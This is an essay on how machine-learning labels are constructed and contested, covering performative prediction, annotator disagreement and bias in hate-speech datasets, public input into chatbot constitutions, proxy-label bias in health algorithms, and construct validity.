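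In *Social Construction, Social Roles, and Stability* (2003), Ron Mallon questions whether the people a label describes must keep changing. If everyone knows a label and consistently treats those who bear it in the same way, the label may keep them from changing. For example, employers who believe that ex-prisoners are unreliable do not hire them, some of the rejected applicants return to crime, and the next employer finds the belief confirmed. Ex-prisoners would then be a stable kind, and predictions about them could be reliable, but their situation would also be unjust. Reliable predictions therefore do not prove that people were like that before they were labelled.

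### A prediction that helps to make itself true

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt put this kind of feedback into mathematical form. Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once people react to it, the model's performative risk is:

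PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if its use produces data on which no other model would do better. Its owner can retrain it on fresh data and get the same model back.

Suppose a lender predicts what share of a group of borrowers will default, and call the predicted share s. The lender charges more interest when s is higher, and some borrowers then cannot keep up with the payments. Let the result be:

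actual default rate = 0.1 + 0.3s

Without any prediction, 10% of the group would default. The lender predicts 10%, raises its charges to match, and finds that 13% default. It corrects its prediction to 13%, but the higher charges push the default rate up again.

| Lender's prediction | Share who then default |
|---|---|
| none | 10% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 13% | 13.9% |
| 13.9% | 14.17% |
| 14.29% | 14.29% |

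Prediction and outcome agree when s = 0.1 + 0.3s. Subtracting 0.3s from both sides gives 0.7s = 0.1, so s = 0.1/0.7, or about 14.3%. Out of 10,000 borrowers, about 1,429 default, whereas 1,000 would have defaulted without the prediction. An auditor who compares the lender's forecasts with its records will find them accurate. To discover the extra 429 defaults, the auditor would need a group of similar borrowers whose interest did not depend on the forecast.

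In this example, the making claim is true, because the prediction caused three in ten of the defaults, but the truth claim is false. Each percentage point added to the prediction raises the default rate by only 0.3 points. If the lender predicted 25% and every regulator accepted the figure, 17.5% of borrowers would default and the prediction would be wrong. Even the 14.3% prediction is correct only because 14.3% of borrowers default.

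The lender's corrections settle down because each is only 0.3 times as large as the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If the lender measures its loss by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that 0.3 is less than 1. If the response were greater than 1, as in a bank run, each correction would be larger than the one before.

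A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the risk can be measured as the average squared gap between prediction and result. At the stable, accurate prediction of 14.3%, this is about 0.122. If the lender falsely predicted that nobody would default, 10% of borrowers still would, but the risk would fall to 0.100, because cheap loans lead to fewer defaults and rare events are easier to predict.

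Here the prediction with the lower error would also be good for borrowers, but only by luck. In a riskier group whose default rate was 0.6 + 0.3s, predicting that everyone will default would give the lowest error, and it would raise the actual default rate to 90%. A developer who looked only for the lowest error would have a reason to push people into default, because their outcomes would then be easier to predict.

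### Measuring the power to change people

Lenders differ in how far they can move their borrowers. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a way to measure this in *Performative Power* (2022). They define a firm's performative power over a population U as:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

Performative power is the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause. F is the set of actions open to the firm. For each person u in the population, z(u) is that person's data as things stand, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. The formula averages the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over everyone, then takes the largest average that any action in F could produce ("sup").

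Suppose the lender now predicts 14.3% and could predict anything from 0 to 30%. We can measure distance as the change in each borrower's chance of default. Predicting 0 would lower the rate to 10%, a change of 4.3 points, and predicting 30% would raise it to 19%, a change of 4.7 points. The lender's performative power is the larger change, 4.7 percentage points. If dissatisfied borrowers could easily go elsewhere, the 0.3 in the example would shrink, and so would the lender's power. In the theoretical model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly has the most performative power, while competition and outside options reduce it.

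Performative power is much narrower than Foucault's idea of power, which does not belong to any one person or firm. If every lender in a country buys the same credit score, a borrower gains nothing by switching lenders. One lender that ignored the score might change very little, so each lender would have low performative power even though the score affected everyone. A researcher could treat the company that sells the score as the firm in the formula, but would have to know in advance to look there.

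The measure is useful because an experiment can estimate it. For *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' search results at random. Moving the top Google result down by one place cut its clicks by roughly 40%. The experiment measured a search engine's power over what people click on, so the effects of labels on people need to be tested separately.

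The best-known experiment on this question is described in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968). Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to make rapid progress. But they had picked the names at random, so the label could not have described the children. A year later, the labelled children had gained more on an intelligence test than the others, mostly in the two youngest year groups.

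Researchers argued for decades about that result. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the later studies in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005) and concluded that the effect is real but usually small, and that it tends to fade instead of building up. It may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups. They also concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because they are accurate. In the lending example, this would mean that the 0.3 is closer to zero in most classrooms.

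A study of a modern prediction system found a similar result. Wisconsin's state schools use software that estimates each pupil's risk of dropping out, so that staff can offer help. If the help worked, labelling pupils as high-risk would make the label less accurate, because some of them would graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), by Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Hardt and Rediet Abebe, used nearly ten years of data to compare pupils whose scores fell just above and just below the threshold for a higher-risk label.

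The system ranked pupils accurately. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by looking only at pupils' schools and districts, without scoring individuals. Most of what the label described seems to have existed before anyone applied it.

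## When annotators disagree, whose answer counts?

A school that predicts a pupil will drop out eventually learns whether she did, but no later event shows whether a comment is "hateful". The platform usually has only its annotators' answers to go on, and these often conflict, so it needs a rule for combining them into one label. Two platforms with the same answers but different rules can end up with different ground truths.

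### Counting votes and weighing them

Suppose three annotators read a comment that contains a coded slur, an ordinary-looking word used on certain forums to insult an ethnic group. Two see nothing wrong and choose "not hateful", while the third chooses "hateful". A majority vote makes the label "not hateful" and treats all three as equally reliable.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed weighing the answers rather than taking a majority vote. They were writing about patient records, which contain errors but can't be checked against the patient's true answers because nobody has them. Their model assumes that each item has one hidden true label and that each annotator has their own error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the move from majority voting to these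 models a milestone.

The model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the chance of each answer for each true label. A cautious annotator might recognise only 60% of hateful comments but wrongly flag just 2% of harmless ones. With these tables, the probability that the true label is k follows from Bayes' rule:

P(true label is k, given the answers) ∝ π_k × product over annotators of P(annotator's answer, if the true label is k)

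Here π_k is the share of items whose true label is k. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only if the annotators make their mistakes independently.

Suppose half of all comments are hateful, and each annotator is equally accurate on hateful and harmless ones. The two who chose "not hateful" have an accuracy of 0.8. The result then depends on the third annotator:

| | Third annotator's accuracy is 0.6 | Third annotator's accuracy is 0.95 |
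|---|---|---|
| Chance of these answers if the comment is hateful | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.038 |
| Chance of these answers if it is not | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.032 |
| Probability that it is hateful | 0.024 / 0.280 ≈ 9% | 0.038 / 0.070 ≈ 54% |

The three answers are the same in both columns. The label changes because the second column uses a much higher accuracy for the third annotator, on the assumption that she knows the slur. Her accuracy has to exceed 16/17, or about 94%, for her answer to outweigh the other two.

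A computer can estimate these accuracies without knowing the true labels. It starts with a guess at the labels, often the majority vote, and scores each annotator against it. It then uses the scores as weights to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm named in the title of Dawid and Skene's paper.

The method can go wrong when annotators share a blind spot. Suppose the three annotators label 100 comments and agree on 90. The other ten contain the coded slur, which only the third annotator recognises, so the first two mislabel them all. Because the model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, it gives a much lower probability to two people making the same ten mistakes than to one person making ten. It therefore rates the third annotator 90% accurate and the others 100%, and labels all ten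 comments "not hateful".

Researchers can correct this by supplying some labels they already trust. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene model to combine the answers of two language models, and started the calculation from 400 labels assigned by people. This makes the estimates depend less on the majority and more on whoever labelled the 400 examples. If those people had never seen the slur either, they would repeat the error.

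A later model called GLAD also allows for difficult items. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), it sets an annotator's chance of being right at:

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. With an ability of 2, an annotator is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 55% of the time when β = 0.1. GLAD can therefore treat a split vote as a sign that the comment is hard to judge. But it still assumes that there is one correct label to find.

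### Black American English marked as offensive

A shared blind spot may have affected widely used datasets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. They used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

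They then trained a classifier on the smaller collection. Among tweets the workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in AAE and 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. Yet it was more accurate overall on AAE, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both results can be true only if the workers labelled nearly nine in ten AAE tweets offensive, which left few others for the classifier to flag wrongly.

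These figures don't prove that the workers were mistaken. The smaller collection's creators gathered tweets starting from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms, which may have turned up more offensive tweets in one dialect than in the other. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in AAE, which is reasonable for tweets in general but less safe for tweets found this way.

Their experiment is better evidence because all the workers judged the same tweets. They collected five answers to each of 1,351 tweets from three separate sets of workers. One set saw only the tweet, another was told its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% for those told the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to consider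 race. When workers were asked whether a tweet offended them personally, only the prompt about race made a significant difference.

Smart and colleagues therefore overstated the result when they reported that the bias disappeared in this experiment. The experiment still suggests that some disagreement comes from missing information rather than different values. However, three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

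### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators can also disagree when they all understand the words. In a second study, reported in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, for example by asking why there is no white history month.

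People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call these five posts racist (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm were more likely to (0.53), and conservatives were less likely to than liberals (−0.44). The first result is partly built in, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and people who score highly on it already agree with much of what the posts imply. But it still matters to a company that hires annotators without asking what they believe.

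The annotators' own race mattered less. Black participants rated the five posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, and the two groups' ratings of posts in AAE did not differ significantly. A larger set of 571 posts, each rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators, also showed no effect of race on ratings of AAE. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do little to solve the problem found in 2019. Training annotators in the dialect, or choosing people who speak it, would address the problem more directly.

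In other studies, people's experiences did affect their answers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+. The number of flags doesn't show whether these people recognise threats that others miss, as philosophers known as standpoint theorists would expect, or apply a stricter standard to the same threats.

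### What a single answer costs

Most benchmarks hide this disagreement by comparing a model's answer with a single label for each comment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculates how models would score against each annotator's own opinion.

They first had to separate opinions from slips, such as a misread comment or a stray click. Their main dataset came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse. It contains 1.8 million comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people, and about 100,000 annotations in which the same person rated the same comment more than once. If an annotator departs from her usual answer with probability p, two of her answers will differ with probability:

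2p(1 − p)

When annotators labelled the same comment twice, their two answers differed 29.1% of the time on comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators had called toxic. This implies that about 17.6% of answers on such comments are slips, meaning that they don't match the annotator's settled opinion. If six people call such a comment toxic and four do not, Gordon and colleagues would estimate that 54% of the answers are settled opinions that it is toxic, 28% are settled opinions that it is not, and 18% are slips.

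They scored models by ROC AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. One popular model scored 0.973 against the usual majority labels but only 0.726 against annotators' settled opinions. An ideal model that always gave the majority's answer would score 0.734, so better engineering could hardly have improved the real one. (The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but that compares the best published model with the ideal one.)

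The effect was much smaller for tasks on which people mostly agree. An ideal model would still be 99.7% accurate at choosing between two senses of a word and 91.1% accurate at naming the object in a picture, compared with 62.6% at judging whether an article was credible.

The toxicity model scored lower because the new measure includes people whom no single answer could satisfy, not because the model had become worse. It measures how many users would object to a platform's decision, but not who would be right, because an annotator who misunderstands the coded slur every time still counts as having a settled opinion.

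### Choosing a jury

A platform that cannot satisfy everyone can still choose openly whom to follow. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, which might include four Black women and three conservatives. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

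Predicting individuals worked better than predicting groups. A standard model's ratings differed from those of individual annotators by 0.90 points on average. The difference fell to 0.81 in a version given only each annotator's groups, and to 0.61 in the full version. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Members of a group often disagree, so reserving a jury seat for a woman doesn't determine what that juror will think.

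Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The dataset's annotators were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones, and they reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard model's decisions. The reversals tended to involve comments that the annotators had disagreed about.

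Some of the reversals may have had little to do with who was on the jury, because the jury system also predicted average ratings better than the standard model when the mix of annotators stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, the researchers would have had to run the jury system with the dataset's original mix of annotators and compare the decisions.

The "jurors" are also predictions, so they do not hear arguments or change their minds, and nobody asks the real annotators whether they agree with the votes predicted for them. In an American court, lawyers on both sides help select the jury. Here the moderator selects it alone, and a moderator who wanted a racist jury could choose one. Gordon and colleagues write that their system is unlikely to "dramatically re-order the existing power structures", and recommend that platforms publish their juries so that users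 can challenge them.

### Keeping more than one answer

Other researchers want to stop reducing annotators' answers to a single label. In 2022 the linguist Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that isn't simply error. Perspectivism is the view that datasets should preserve this variation and that developers should train and test models on it.

Newer datasets often record reasons as well as answers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes two that ask annotators to explain their labels as they assign them. An older dataset had other people write the explanations afterwards, so it could not show what the original annotators were thinking. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) presents two collections on how readers connect the parts of a text, such as whether they think two phrases refer to the same thing. Both keep several people's answers,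 with detailed comments on each. Comments like these would let an annotator explain a coded slur they had recognised, but the Latin American workers who disagreed with their requester's definition of hate could usually only pick from a menu.

A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements tests whether models can use such data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third competition, which used four datasets and drew entries from 15 teams. Models predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label in one task, and each annotator's answer in the other. For one item, four annotators rated how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4, so their average of 1.25 would not represent any annotator's view.

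The most successful team, Opt-ICL, gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. These examples improved its predictions considerably, while age, gender and similar details added almost nothing. Another team's smaller model did improve when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Opt-ICL's result fits what Gordon and colleagues found with their juries, that a person's earlier answers predict their judgment better than the groups they belong to.

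Predicting individual annotators' answers remained difficult. One dataset contains short online exchanges in nine languages, and annotators judged whether each reply was ironic. Opt-ICL predicted the wrong answer 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The competition was also easier than real use in one respect, because every annotator in the test had appeared in the training data.

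Predicted shares also need some caution, because each irony item had about five annotators on average. If 30% of the population would call a reply ironic, the share among five random people will differ from that figure by about 17 percentage points on average. A dataset can therefore preserve disagreement and still give a poor estimate of how common each view is.

### Telling a viewpoint from a mistake

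If two out of five foragers think a death cap is edible, a label of "40% edible" accurately describes the foragers but could kill anyone who uses it to choose a mushroom. A perspectivist who keeps every answer may give errors the same weight as considered opinions. The problem also affects hate speech labels, because some annotators do not know what a word means.

Perspectivists can reply that they don't have to treat all variation alike. Högberg and colleagues accept that some of it comes from inattention or lack of expertise. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical version of this reply. It drops the assumption of a single shared truth and divides disagreement into differences in what annotators believe the label should be and inconsistency in how they express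 those beliefs. Asking people twice, as Jigsaw did for its dataset, helps measure that inconsistency.

But someone who consistently believes that death caps are edible would pass this test. Asking annotators for their reasons reveals more. For VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. All four then judged whether each explanation, including their own, was valid for its label. An annotator who rejects her own reason has probably found a mistake. If all four accept the reasons for two different labels, the sentences may well allow two readings.

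This method can fail, since annotators can all accept a bad reason or reject a good one they don't understand. It works best when others can check the reason. If the reason is "This word means X on that forum," anyone can look for examples. If the two annotators who missed the coded slur see the examples and change their answers, their first answers were mistakes by their own standards.

Suppose three annotators all understand a slur in a comment, but one thinks a comment is hateful only if it calls for violence. More examples won't settle the disagreement, because it is about the definition of "hateful", and a perspectivist has good reason to record both answers. How much annotators disagree doesn't show whether they define the label differently or some of them are mistaken. Radiologists disagree about whether a tumour is present, even though that question has a correct answer, and a whole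 team of annotators may misread a slur in the same way.

Even with a perfect record of everyone's views, the platform must still decide whether to remove a comment that 40% of annotators call hateful. Setting the threshold for removal at 50% follows the majority, while setting it at 30% gives more weight to the people who object. Perspectivism moves this choice from the dataset to the platform's policy, where outsiders are more likely to notice it.

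### Asking the public

Some AI companies have let outsiders help write the rules for chatbots. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge answers. In the experiment, about 1,000 American adults voted on possible principles through an online system called Polis and could propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

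Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and looks for statements that each group supports. Its measure, group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' levels of support. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300:

| | Support in group A | Support in group B | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
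| Statement 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Ranking by majority support would put statement 1 first, while group-aware consensus strongly favours statement 2. Group-aware consensus protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also gives each group nearly a veto. In the experiment, statements that put the common good above individual rights, or the reverse, failed because the groups disagreed about them. Because a principle can be right and still divide people, a rule that selects what is widely acceptable may leave out what a minority most needs.

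About half of the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version emphasized impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories. The models did not differ noticeably in the political views they expressed.

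Participants had more influence than most annotators do, because they could add statements to the list they were voting on. But Anthropic and its partner chose to ask only Americans who were somewhat familiar with AI, and wrote the first statements. They also removed statements they considered irrelevant or unworkable, and reworded the rest for training. Anthropic did not have to use the resulting model.

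In a similar exercise, *Collective alignment* (published August 2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed it to address some of the disagreements but not others, so the public's influence again depended on the company's consent.

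For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see who preferred which answers. Some models ranked several places higher or lower depending on which region the raters came from. Participants chose their own words and topics, although the researchers asked for some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects. All the conversations were in English, which excluded most of the world's population.

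The answers on offer can restrict raters as much as the questions do. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did. If a rater in India and a rater in Italy want different things but see two nearly identical answers, their choices will reveal little of the difference. The researchers therefore had a model write varied answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages for a dataset called Community Alignment. Raters could then express preferences that the usual answers would have hidden, but they still chose from options that someone else had designed.

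## Can a label be wrong when everyone in charge accepts it?

Giving the public a say changes who chooses the labels, but even a label that everyone accepts may be mistaken. Realists stress this possibility because, if the people in charge of a label can find out that it was wrong all along, their acceptance can't have made it right. Researchers have made such discoveries in medicine, where they can compare a label with a patient's body.

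### Cost as a label for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict what the patient's care will cost the following year. Its users want to know who is most ill, so cost is a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what they want to predict. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. For other patients in the top 45%, the hospital asked their doctors to consider the programme.

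Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses, while white patients with the same score averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of illness. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the lower spending, including travel, work and childcare, distrust of the health system,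 and discrimination by doctors.

Suppose that each chronic illness adds $1,800 to a patient's yearly bill, and that poor access to care takes $1,800 off. One patient has four illnesses and good access, and another has five illnesses and poor access:

4 × $1,800 = $7,200

5 × $1,800 − $1,800 = $7,200

A model that predicted both bills perfectly would give these patients the same score. Improving a model's accuracy wouldn't help, because the second patient's extra illness doesn't affect the label.

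The study's best-known result is that the Black share of patients who qualify automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. Separately, they trained three new models that differed only in their labels, and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

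| Label used in training | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Replacing total cost with chronic illness as the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The new top group accounted for less of the spending but more of the illness.

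### Who had accepted the cost label

Cost was the industry's standard label. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. Doctors at the hospital could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, but this had little effect on the racial mix. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

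According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the findings. The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The excess existed while the company and its customers were content with the old label, and it would have continued if nobody had measured it.

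A defender of the old label could say that cost is a reasonable target because insurers also run these programmes to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this but point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies. Even an insurer that cared only about savings might do better to predict avoidable costs.

Someone persuaded by Foucault could object that the number of chronic illnesses is a label too, since patients are diagnosed only if they see a doctor, and somebody decides which conditions count. But if Black patients see doctors less often, their records probably leave out some of their illnesses, which would make the real gap larger than the study found. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also show a gap, and they don't depend on how anyone counts diagnoses.

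Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied a method called AEquity to the cost example. With a racially balanced sample of only 1,024 patients, AEquity could identify which of the three labels in the table produced the least bias, but it can find a better label only if someone has proposed it.

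Widespread use is poor evidence that anyone has checked a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could hardly have noticed how often the software was wrong.

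### Knee pain that the grades missed

Obermeyer also published a study of knee arthritis in 2021 with the computer scientist Emma Pierson and others. Radiologists usually grade the disease from X-rays on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had often inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress, but this follows only if the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain.

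Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict pain from X-rays. Their label was each patient's own report of pain in that knee, on a 100-point scale, instead of a radiologist's grade. Slides published by the National Academies explain the reasoning: if a network can predict pain from a picture of the knee, the pain comes from the knee. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Among the others, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average:

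| Comparison | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's score explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, with a wide 95% confidence interval (3.2 to 11.8). It also explained 2.0 times as much of the gap between income groups and 3.6 times as much of the gap between levels of education. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, so stress and other causes outside the knee may still matter. The network was a weak predictor of any one person's pain, explaining 16% of the variation between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

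An X-ray might also contain clues to a patient's race, and a network that picked up those clues could shrink the racial gap without finding anything painful in the knee. The researchers showed that the network's score still predicted pain within each racial group, so it had not learned only race. In a more informative test, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much as the grade, which suggests that some of the relevant features are easier to learn from Black patients' knees.

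The radiologists applied their scale correctly, but their grades did not capture everything that was causing pain. A network trained to copy the grades would have had the same gap, however well it scored. The better label came from patients' own reports of pain, which doctors tend to trust less than an X-ray. Foucault wanted historians to recover knowledge that experts dismiss. A realist would agree with him here, but on the grounds that the patients' reports contain information about the knee.

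*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as an example of an algorithm designed to remedy an inequality. In the study's simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might be eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they could not observe how surgeons decide or whether these patients would benefit.

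### Construct validity

Psychologists face the same problem with their tests. A construct is a concept, such as intelligence or depression, that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is how well a test measures it. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging validity by whether a test's results relate to other measurements as theory predicts. For example, people who score high on a good depression test should tend to sleep poorly.

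Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought this confused validity with the evidence for it. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they gave a realist definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if:

1. the attribute exists, and
2. variation in the attribute causes variation in the test's results.

A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. Correlation isn't enough for measurement. A bathroom scale gives some information about height, because tall people tend to weigh more, but it doesn't measure height.

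The definition does not require anyone to accept the test. If every doctor agreed to use bathroom scales to measure height, the scales would still measure weight. The definition also explains what is wrong with some of the labels that platform workers produce. When workers choose "not hateful" because they have learned what the requester wants, changes in the requester's wishes cause changes in the labels. The labels then measure those wishes, even if the column is named "hateful".

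The cost label is harder to rule out, because it seems to pass. Illness exists, and sicker people generally need more care, which costs more. The trouble is that access to care also affects cost. A further condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance, deals with this. For people with the same level of illness, h, the expected cost should be the same in both groups:

E[cost | illness = h, Black] = E[cost | illness = h, white]

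Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had medical costs averaging $1,801 a year less than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Cost therefore depends on illness, but not in the same way for everyone.

A developer can't check these conditions from a model's accuracy. In a commentary that Stoyanovich and Wood include in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus note that many different causal stories could have produced the same dataset. Choosing between them takes experiments and knowledge of the field. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers of hospital software whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs.

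Borsboom's first condition, that the attribute being measured exists, is the harder one for social labels to meet. Blood sugar clearly exists, but "toxicity" may be a loose name for several things, such as swearing, threats and contempt, with no single attribute behind them. In that case a label for toxicity would not be valid by Borsboom's definition, and training annotators better would not fix it. Realism about measurement therefore gives a reason to reject some labels that look scientific.

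### Can something constructed be accurate?

Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, including one that comes from a scientific instrument. They call the process "contingent, and therefore subjective" because each ground truth depends on people's choices.

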